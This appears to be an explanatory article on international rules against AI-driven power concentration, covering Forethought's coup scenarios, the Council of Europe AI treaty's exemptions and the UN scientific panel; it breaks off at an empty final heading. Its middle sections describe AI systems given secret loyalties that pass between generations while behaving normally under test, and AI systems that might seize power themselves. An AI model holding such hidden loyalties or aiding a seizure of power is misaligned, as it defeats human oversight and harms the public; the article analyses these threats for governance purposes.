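# International norms and standards for preventing concentration of power through AI

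## How AI could concentrate power, and what international rules can do about it

International norms and standards for preventing concentration of power through AI are rules, in force or proposed, meant to stop a ruler, a company or a state from using AI to gain power nobody else can check. A norm is a shared expectation about what states or companies may do, whether or not it is law. Efforts so far include a Council of Europe treaty, a United Nations process, voluntary declarations, technical standards and talks on autonomous weapons. Others have proposed a coalition of democracies, an outright prohibition and a jointly owned AI project. The rivalry between the United States and China limits all these efforts and proposals, because neither will readily accept a restraint that the other escapes.

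Concentration of power means a lasting shift of political, military or economic control to one person, group, company or state, beyond the reach of existing checks. Voters and competitors can usually reverse the ordinary shifts in power that elections and markets produce. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes an extreme form in which AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets a still higher bar. Its concern is a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future, and it treats even a successful coup in a powerful country as only a step towards that.

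The looser definition is more useful for judging rules, because a treaty body can do little about an order that can no longer be challenged. Rules have to address the steps that lead to it.

### Three situations

In the first situation, a leader or small group seizes power within a state by using AI to escape the constraints of courts, parliament, elections or disobedient officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical popular president who installs AI systems throughout the executive branch. The systems put presidential directives first and run only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, the president replaces them with more AI, and the judges allow it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, who co-wrote the report, gives Venezuela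 as an example of a similar pattern without AI. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but its leaders packed the courts and legislature with loyalists until little remained to check them.

Company dominance occurs when an AI company gains power that governments and competitors can no longer check. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, then most other work, and builds vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots build an army of small drones. 80,000 Hours describes a subtler case, in which a fictional firm supplies the AI advisers that a government council relies on. When the president proposes to block the firm's merger, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal fails.

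No company is close to either position, but a few companies already dominate parts of the industry. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing power for training and running AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few corporations and individuals, according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026).

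In the remaining situation, one state or bloc uses a lead in AI to dictate terms to other states. It could do this through military power or through economic growth alone. If one country's economy grows much faster than everyone else's for long enough, that country ends up with most of the world's resources. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the American economy triples by 2035 while others stagnate, and a council in the United States decides which countries receive AI assistance. Weaker forms of dependence already worry governments. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes a French government commission that feared "a one-way dependence on other countries".

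These situations can overlap. Someone who took power through a coup in the country that leads in AI could also gain influence over the rest of the world. Srivastava and Bullock expect technology companies to cooperate and compete with states at the same time, each drawing on the other's power, rather than replace them. A rule that treats governments and companies as separate problems may therefore miss an alliance between them.

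### Why rulers have needed people who can refuse

Dictators need other people to collect taxes, guard the palace and fire on crowds, and any of these people can shirk, leak or change sides. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that the general who wins wars is also the one best placed to mount a coup, so autocrats tend to promote loyal mediocrities, which leaves the state badly run. Some rulers split their armed forces into rival bodies so that no single commander can take over.

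Coup plotters also depend on other people going along with them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups in terms of what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that everyone else has already given in. That is why they capture radio stations, and why some summon the senior officers, announce that all present support the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of the army can be enough to carry out a coup if the remaining soldiers don't know what the others think.

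In mature democracies, the same logic protects the constitution. Soldiers there are loyal to the law and expect their colleagues to be, so someone trying to seize power has no one to recruit first. Even a successful junta needs the cooperation of the rest of society. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the officers eventually gave way to a more democratic government.

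Sufficiently capable AI could weaken this check by monitoring subordinates or by replacing them, a distinction made by Gunitsky, who wrote on the subject with the security researcher Bruce Schneier. Monitoring requires less advanced technology. A system can flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on an informant who has his own interests. Replacement would weaken the check further. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone planning something on that scale has had to persuade many people that it was at least acceptable, but a ruler with an AI workforce would not. Strikes would also lose their force, because the strikers' labour would no longer be needed.

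### The Forethought report and its safeguards

Forethought's report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this general worry to AI-enabled coups, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI where it would once have needed many people. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and cyber attack, which was well beyond what existed in April 2025. The report identifies three risk factors.

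One way AI could concentrate power is through an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often commander-in-chief, and so has a defensible reason to ask that military robots obey presidential orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. This omission matters only when the two conflict. There is no easy technical fix, because a robot that refuses unlawful orders would have to determine what is lawful during a constitutional crisis, when the authorities themselves disagree.

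Secret loyalties are harder to see. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The report traces a path by which one could spread:

1. A company's chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow instructions.
2. The executive tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor while behaving normally under test.
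4. The military buys systems that descend from these models, or that these models designed.

Few people would need to know about the tampering at any stage, and not every machine would need to have the loyalty built in. Davidson suggests that 10% could be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, which is Singh's argument applied to robots. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of defences against such tampering, rates insiders as a moderately likely threat and warns that company executives could be strongly tempted.

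The last factor is exclusive access to frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, or a government decision to centralise development could leave very few organisations building them. Access could also narrow inside those organisations. Safety rules may keep a dangerous model from the public and most employees, but a chief executive or president can demand an exemption. That person would have better strategic advice and hacking tools than any opponent, and could use them to bring about the other two factors.

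Forethought proposes rules for how AI is used. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties into AI models. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, the military should draw on several independent AI developers, and government AI should not serve a political party. Outside auditors would back up these rules by searching models and training data for secret loyalties, and AI companies' security would have to hold against even their own chief executives. To give other people the means to object, companies would disclose what their internal models can do and share access with legislators, auditors and others, and governments would avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers required one.

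Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a government's contract with a supplier, involve a second party who would resist their removal, and that many usurpers are opportunists who act only when nothing stands in their way. This seems right, but it is a weaker answer to a determined leader who already controls the ministries and the courts. A rule with parties outside the country looks most attractive in that case.

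### Doubts about the threat

Power may stay spread out. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI might never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone a decisive lead, and that voters, legislators and the press will fight to keep the power they have. Cheap AI could help them. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a future in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein, 2026) finds that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also gives activists the means to organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

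Forethought also accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. The main question is therefore who gets access to which capabilities, and when. Equal access to models would not remove the risk entirely, since a government can combine the same model with police, prisons and tax records. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems deployed under different regimes, from the United States to China, and finds features that enable authoritarianism in both democracies and autocracies. Centralised systems run by security and military institutions often escaped formal oversight.

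Another doubt is whether AI systems would obey. A ruler who replaces generals with software still depends on others. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that AI raises a state's capacity while making the ruler dependent on AI agents and on the firms that provide them. A ruler who feared that the systems had goals of their own might not dare to attempt a coup. Forethought responds that a plotter might fail to notice such goals, and the coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves.

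*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that links to Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company must get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. These figures come from gut estimates fed through a simple model, with wide ranges, so the ranking of the routes is more informative than the exact numbers. If that ranking is roughly right, rules that bind only companies leave most of the risk unaddressed.

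Some people would accept some concentration of power for safety, because a single developer would have no rival to race against, and fewer people with access to dangerous capabilities would mean fewer chances of misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that concentration alone is not enough to show that catastrophe would follow, and that wide diffusion is not automatically safe either. Much depends on whether people can still contest decisions and correct mistakes. 80,000 Hours argues that there are other ways to manage the risks of racing and misuse, and that the struggle to become the sole power could itself make everyone more reckless.

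The same organisation notes that stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to take power, but may make it easier for a government official to do so. A rule can therefore work well in one of the three situations and badly in another.

### Kinds of international rule

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties between states. A state usually takes on these duties only when it ratifies the treaty, which means formally agreeing to be bound after signing. Treaties carry more legal weight than the alternatives, but they are slow to negotiate and normally bind companies only through the national laws that each party passes. Many also contain a national security exemption, which frees a state from its duties when it acts to protect its security. This leaves a gap in protection against AI-enabled coups, which would most likely start in the army or the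 intelligence services.

Soft law covers declarations, principles and codes that create expectations but no legal duty. Governments can agree on it in months, and companies can sign it directly. It can also make binding law easier to adopt later. Its weakness is that a signatory loses little by ignoring it.

A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure for checking a product or organisation. It might set out how to test a model for secret loyalties, or how many people must approve a change to a model's training. Standards are usually voluntary until a law or a large customer requires them, and they can then spread across borders through contracts. They are limited by the available science, so an auditor cannot certify that a model has no secret loyalties if nobody yet knows how to detect them.

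Some prohibitions rely more on stigma than on courts. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, yet it helped make the weapon disreputable well beyond its members. Stigma can also wear off. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a comparable taboo for AI.

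International rules matter because national law can fail to restrain concentrated power, even with courts and police to enforce it. Someone who seizes power within a state may come to control the courts and police that should restrain them. The home government of a dominant company may prefer to promote it as a national champion rather than restrain it, and the government of a dominant state has little reason to protect foreigners from its own advantage. National rules can also be weak. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Competition between states is another problem, because a government that requires several officers to approve each order to its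 military AI will worry about a rival that does not, and only a shared rule can ease that worry.

International rules offer limited protection because they have no police of their own, and a ruler ready to overthrow a constitution will not hesitate to leave a treaty. Forethought assigns most of its proposed safeguards to companies and national governments. At the international level, it briefly proposes oversight by allied nations, support for AI development and chip supply in more than one country, and agreements modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent.

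An international rule can change what people expect others to do. If Singh is right that the outcome of a coup depends on those expectations, a limit that many governments have publicly endorsed would give officers, civil servants, engineers and foreign suppliers a shared way to recognize a violation, and some reason to think that others will also refuse to cooperate. This works only while people still hold those jobs. If AI systems replace them, the rule would have to be built into those systems beforehand.

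Five questions help to tell how much a given rule could do:

1. Whom does it bind? A rule may apply to states, companies or individual officials, and an exemption may free the very people it most needs to restrain.
2. Which situations does it reach? A limit on companies may do nothing about a president, and a limit on presidents may do nothing about a foreign power.
3. What does it forbid or require? "Respect democracy" is hard to breach in any way that others can prove, whereas "no single person may command this many armed robots" is not.
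4. How does anyone check compliance? This is the problem of verification, the means by which outsiders establish whether a party keeps its commitments. Software is easier to hide than a missile.
5. Who stays outside? A rule without the United States or China leaves out a state with a realistic chance of dominating the others, and gives its rival a reason to leave too.

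## The Council of Europe treaty on AI and democracy

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title adds human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, is separate from the European Union, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. States outside Europe can also join its treaties. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives its cybercrime convention as an example of one that gained influence well beyond the continent.

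The treaty is relevant to concentration of power because it requires governments to act against uses of AI that undermine the separation of powers or the independence of judges. But a government need not apply it to national security work, and each government chooses how far to apply it to companies. The treaty was not yet in force as of October 2026.

A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them. The Council of Europe rarely uses this form, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025). The committee that studied the options in 2020 thought that states would join a framework convention more readily, and that it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

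### The duty to protect democratic institutions

The treaty's main provision on power is Article 5, which requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes (Council of Europe, 2024). These include the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. A second paragraph covers fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

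The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) lists what governments may wish to protect under this article, including checks and balances between the branches of government, effective oversight of the executive, independent media, a range of political parties, and free and fair elections. Anyone trying to seize power within a state would have to undermine most of these.

Article 5 would give a government accused of breaching it plenty of room to dispute the accusation. The phrase "seek to ensure" requires a government only to try. Because a government may "maintain" existing measures, it can comply without passing a new law. The explanatory report also accepts administrative measures and non-binding guidance, and it acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of democratic institutions and processes.

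Earlier drafts of the treaty went further. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that those from 2022 and early 2023 applied directly to private as well as public actors and gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as access to records and human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped both features. The published documents do not show which governments wanted these changes, because the drafting group met confidentially and the Council of Europe keeps national positions secret.

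### The choice over private companies

Under Article 3, a party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a public service. For other private activity, it need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

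Those other measures may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report, so a government could try to meet its duty by encouraging companies to follow a code of conduct. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that this lack of clarity makes the law less predictable, which matters especially because private companies play a large part in developing and deploying AI.

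The clause was a compromise between the European Union and the United States, which dominated the talks. Hoxtell, who interviewed participants, reports that EU officials wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. American negotiators could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, since Congress had not agreed on how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. The Americans largely prevailed, but the European Commission won the requirement that each state declare its choice. Company representatives said little because they realised early that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them.

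In 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, called for safeguards against the concentration of "data, information, power and influence" in a few large companies. Ævarsdóttir (2024) recalls this request in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report to the Assembly, and calls the separate treatment of the private sector a significant loophole. The final treaty contains no safeguard against this concentration and does not expressly regulate the economic and market side of AI, so mergers, market shares and control over chips are largely outside its scope.

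### The exemptions

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that such activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's own democratic institutions. Civil society groups fought to have that understanding added, according to Hoxtell.

According to the explanatory report, the exemption covers an activity only to the extent that it relates to national security, and ordinary policing stays inside the treaty unless national security is at stake. Other human rights treaties still require security measures that interfere with human rights to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. But once the exemption applies, the AI treaty no longer requires the government to provide risk assessments, remedies and oversight.

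Article 3(4) separately exempts all matters of national defence, without the conditions attached to the national security exemption. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the whole organisation out of defence. Other international law still applies to military AI, and governments discuss autonomous weapons in other forums. But the treaty as it stands cannot prohibit armed robots that obey one person, and such a prohibition is among the most important safeguards against an AI-enabled coup.

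The last exemption covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups wanted clear duties from the design stage. Hoxtell reports that government officials resisted because they feared stifling innovation.

This exemption matters for secret loyalties, since someone would probably insert one during training. According to the explanatory report, a system that later comes into use should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design and development. A tampered model would therefore fall under the treaty on release, if anyone could detect the tampering. It is less clear whether the treaty covers a model that a company uses only internally, because it does not define "made available for use". A company could argue that its most capable system is still under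 development even while that system helps to run the company.

### Risk assessment, remedies and oversight

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This work continues throughout a system's life and includes, where appropriate, tests before first use. The Council of Europe and Britain's Alan Turing Institute developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for such assessments. According to Hoxtell, 100 participants from 30 countries attended a HUDERIA training session in June 2025.

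Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with democracy, but it decides for itself what to do about them. Before the final round of talks, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in EU institutions, regretted the absence of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the treaty itself would forbid from the outset, and suggested the Council of Europe's ban on human cloning as a precedent (EDPS, 2024).

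The remedies in Articles 14 and 15 protect individuals. When an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person should be able to complain to a competent authority and obtain enough information to contest a decision. Each party judges what counts as a significant effect, and it may limit disclosure on security grounds. Article 14 concerns violations of human rights, and Article 5 has no remedy of its own. A parliament that gradually lost influence to an automated executive would therefore have no complaint, though a judge who lost a post might.

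Each party must also set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, with the independence, powers and expertise to do so. According to the explanatory report, this body may sit inside a government department. Ævarsdóttir proposed giving such bodies explicit powers to investigate and to act on complaints, and also proposed protection for whistleblowers, but the final text includes neither. Whistleblower protection would have been especially useful because stopping a usurper depends on officials and engineers who are willing to object.

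At the international level, the parties oversee one another through a Conference of the Parties, in which each has a seat. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding, and the treaty provides no court, inspectors or penalties. A party can also withdraw, which takes effect a little over three months after it gives notice. Since the parties will write the Conference's rules only after the treaty enters into force, the states that ratify early will largely decide how thorough the reports must be.

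### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

Some web pages report that this has already happened. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) states that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. Official records contradict this. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register showed 21 signatures, one ratification and no date of entry into force (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). It listed the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and did not list France under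 its own name. The Council of Europe, which keeps the original records, also lists a single party on its treaty page.

That party is the European Union, which ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. If all four arrived in mid-December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

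Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. The United States signed under President Biden, but Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump, whose administration has pulled back from multilateral AI rules in general.

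Only three signatories have a declaration on companies in the Dutch register, and each takes a different approach:

| Signatory | How it will address private companies | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them | No |
| European Union | Apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, with other EU laws in support | Yes |
| Ukraine | Take "other appropriate measures" | No |

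The EU's ratification changes little inside the EU, where the AI Act, its main law on AI, already applies. EU negotiators knew that complying with the act would satisfy the treaty. They wanted to gain influence abroad, and the European Commission described joining as a valuable opportunity to foster a common international approach.

### A prime minister ranks judges by loyalty

A hypothetical case shows how these provisions work together. Suppose the treaty is in force and the prime minister of a member state hires a contractor to build an AI system. The system reads judgments, emails and public statements, and scores every judge and senior official for loyalty to the government. High scores lead to promotion, and low scores to a transfer or early retirement.

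Before anyone mentions national security, the treaty offers several grounds for objection:

1. **Scope.** The prime minister's office is a public authority and the contractor acts on its behalf, so the whole treaty applies.
2. **Democratic institutions.** The ranking undermines judicial independence and the separation of powers, which Article 5 names. The state must have measures that seek to prevent such a use, although an existing law on judges' tenure might count as one.
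3. **Risk assessment.** The state must assess and reduce the risks to democracy and consider whether to ban the system. Here the government would be judging its own project.
4. **Remedies.** A judge who loses a post can ask for information, contest the decision and complain. This helps only if the judge learns that the score exists.
5. **Oversight.** An independent body should be able to examine whether the state is meeting these duties.

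The prime minister then announces that a foreign intelligence service has recruited several judges, and that the ranking protects national security. The government's lawyers cite Article 3(2). It requires only that an activity be "related to" national security, and searching for foreign agents in the courts plausibly qualifies. If their argument succeeds, the state no longer has to apply any of the duties on the list.

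Their opponents can reply that the exemption is based on the assumption that security activities respect democratic institutions and human rights law, and a programme to remove independent judges respects neither. A real search for spies would look for evidence of contact with a foreign service, not for disloyalty to the prime minister. The better reading of the treaty is that the exemption does not cover the ranking.

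Nobody has clear authority under the treaty to settle the argument. The national oversight body supervises compliance with the treaty's duties, and the government will insist that none apply. National courts could rule on it, but their judges are the people being ranked. Other parties to the treaty could raise it at the Conference, but the prime minister can ignore the Conference's views.

A dismissed judge might still turn to the European Court of Human Rights. That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which does cover national security, and it could draw on the AI treaty when interpreting the Convention. This may be the strongest protection in the example. However, it existed before the AI treaty, a ruling would probably come long after the judge had left office, and it is unavailable to judges in the United States, Canada or Japan.

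If the prime minister ranked generals instead, the government could rely on the defence exemption, and the treaty would not require it to respect democratic institutions. Ranking generals is more dangerous because plotters need to know which officers would resist them.

Ævarsdóttir proposed a rule that would have handled both versions better. It would have removed the separate defence exemption and let a party restrict the treaty only where an activity was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". The prime minister would then have had to explain why a loyalty score was necessary, whether for judges or generals. But the proposal did not create an international body that could reject the explanation.

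The treaty could still affect what officials do, because Article 5 gives them a public standard for recognising the ranking as illegitimate. The security exemption weakens that effect by giving the prime minister a respectable-sounding defence. Officials who might have refused together may hesitate if they suspect their colleagues believe that defence.

### A company builds the same ranking

Suppose a large AI company builds the ranking for its own use. It scores judges, regulators and ministers by how often they side with the company, and uses the scores to decide whom to lobby or hire and whose political opponents to fund.

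No public authority has asked for this work, so the result depends on where the company operates and what that state has declared. If Norway ratifies and keeps its declaration, it will have to apply Article 5 to the company's activities. The duty would rest on Norway and would affect the company only through Norwegian law. In the EU, the result would depend on whether the AI Act or another EU law restricts the ranking. Data protection law might be the greater obstacle, since the company would be profiling named people. Ukraine would have to address the risk, but could choose a milder measure, possibly a voluntary one. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to some of the leading AI developers, have no declaration in the register.

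If the company sold its ranking to the prime minister, it would be acting on behalf of a public authority and the full treaty would apply. But the national security exemption applies no matter who carries out the activity, so a security contract could exempt the company's work. An alliance between a government and a company might therefore escape the treaty more easily than a company acting alone in a country like Norway.

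Because the ranking targets judges and officials directly, it is also an unusually easy case for the treaty. A company could instead become dominant by buying up computing power or becoming the only supplier of a service the government depends on. Article 5 would apply only once the company's use of AI began to undermine democratic institutions, and by then a government might find it hard to act.

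The treaty does even less to prevent one state from dominating others. It covers what each party allows within its own jurisdiction and does not limit the military or economic advantage a country may gain from AI. A party could use Article 5 to defend its elections against foreign interference, and the explanatory report suggests cybersecurity measures for that purpose. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

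### Whether the exemptions empty the treaty

Many critics think the exemptions defeat the treaty's main purpose. In March 2024, near the end of the talks, AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024) called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. It argued that nothing justified an unconditional waiver of safeguards that usually apply in those fields. ECNL, a European civil liberties group that took part in the talks as an observer, counted 130 signatories and described the emerging text as "a free pass to private companies and security hardliners".

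The final national security clause includes conditions, so "unconditional" is too strong a word for it. The word is accurate for the defence clause, at least as far as this treaty goes. As the prime minister's case shows, a condition that no one has the authority to enforce may not restrain a government that is already pressuring its judges.

Defenders of the treaty usually argue that a stricter one would have attracted fewer members. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few states would adopt. They could compromise because the AI Act would bind them anyway. American negotiators insisted that the United States could sign only if states had a choice over how the treaty applied to companies.

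This defence fits the clause on companies better than the one on national security. On security, the two sides' positions were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly because governments that abuse human rights would then have to accept limits on their security services in order to join. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states regard national security as their own responsibility and had just secured a similar exemption from the AI Act. The security exemption was therefore needed to keep the support of European governments, not to attract distant ones.

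The compromise has also not produced wide membership so far. The United States obtained the clause it wanted on companies but has not ratified the treaty. More than two years after the treaty opened for signature, no individual state is listed in the register as a party. That could change quickly, since four small countries could bring the treaty into force, but it would then not cover the governments and companies most able to concentrate power through AI.

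Others argue that a general treaty can become stronger over time. Ævarsdóttir expects reporting duties and peer pressure to bring progress on companies. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because courts can use the treaty's principles to develop human rights law. The cybercrime convention, which is similarly flexible, has stayed relevant for more than two decades. However, formal change would be slow because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, although willing states could negotiate an additional protocol.

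The exemptions leave much of the treaty intact for ordinary uses of AI by civilian authorities, such as welfare decisions and most policing. They weaken it far more in the armed forces and the security services, where a seizure of power is most likely to begin. Governments could fix some of these weaknesses without renegotiating the treaty. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to national security, but it may choose to. It could also promise to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, as Norway has. A later government could reverse either decision, but it would have to do so openly if the commitment were written into national law.

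## The United Nations panel, dialogue and safety summit

Almost every state is a member of the United Nations, whereas the Council of Europe treaty has only one party so far. Unlike that treaty, the UN's agreements on AI are not legally binding. The UN's current work on AI stems from the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement that member states adopted in September 2024. In it, they agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others.

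At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He warned that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### How the two bodies work

Guterres had convened a group of advisers on AI in 2023. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, shifted the UN's discussion from principles to institutions, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. The advisers also warned that a few private corporations held the main AI capabilities. Governments left most of that concern out of the Compact, according to McNeil (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*.

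Settling the details took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025, governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. This resolution gives the two bodies different jobs:

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
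| What it does | Assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discusses cooperation and shares experience for up to two days a year |
| What it produces | An annual report and shorter thematic briefs | A summary written by two co-chairs |
| What it cannot do | Prescribe policy, demand data from companies or study military AI | Make binding rules or discuss military AI |

The selection process makes it hard for any one government or company to control the Panel. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The United States and China, which dominate AI development, have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino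 journalist.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The resolution does not bar people who have such interests, so a researcher employed by an AI company could serve.

Governments do not approve the Panel's findings, whereas they approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The AI Panel's independence makes it harder for a government to delete an unwelcome sentence about its own companies, but it also makes the report easier to ignore, since no government has approved it.

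The exclusion of military AI matters more for concentration of power because it prevents either body from discussing limits on how many armed robots one person may command. The defence exemption in the Council of Europe treaty leaves the same gap.

### What the Panel says about concentrated power

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

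The preliminary report shows how few countries and companies build advanced AI. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Private companies accounted for 91% of notable models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. At several steps in the production of AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the global market.

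The Panel expects political consequences. It warns that this concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", and it counts power concentration among the "foundational threats to democratic society". It describes several ways this could happen:

- Companies decide in private which safeguards to use and when to release a model. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.
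- Companies with this much capacity may capture the regulators who are supposed to restrain them.
- Countries that rely on foreign computing power are exposed to threats to withdraw it.
- AI surveillance lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations.

The Panel's evidence is strongest on company dominance and on dominance over other states, where it can cite measured shares of models, chips and computing power. Those shares do not show that anyone has escaped existing checks, since a company with most of a market may still obey a court. The Panel says that concentrated computing power and data create a risk of authoritarianism, but it says little about how a leader seizing power within a state would use AI to get past judges, officials or soldiers.

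The Panel could fill this gap with one of its thematic briefs. It has issued one on the risk that AI agents act against their developers' intentions and another on helping countries build AI capacity. Its preliminary report lists child safety, the environment and financial markets among future topics, but not concentration of power.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

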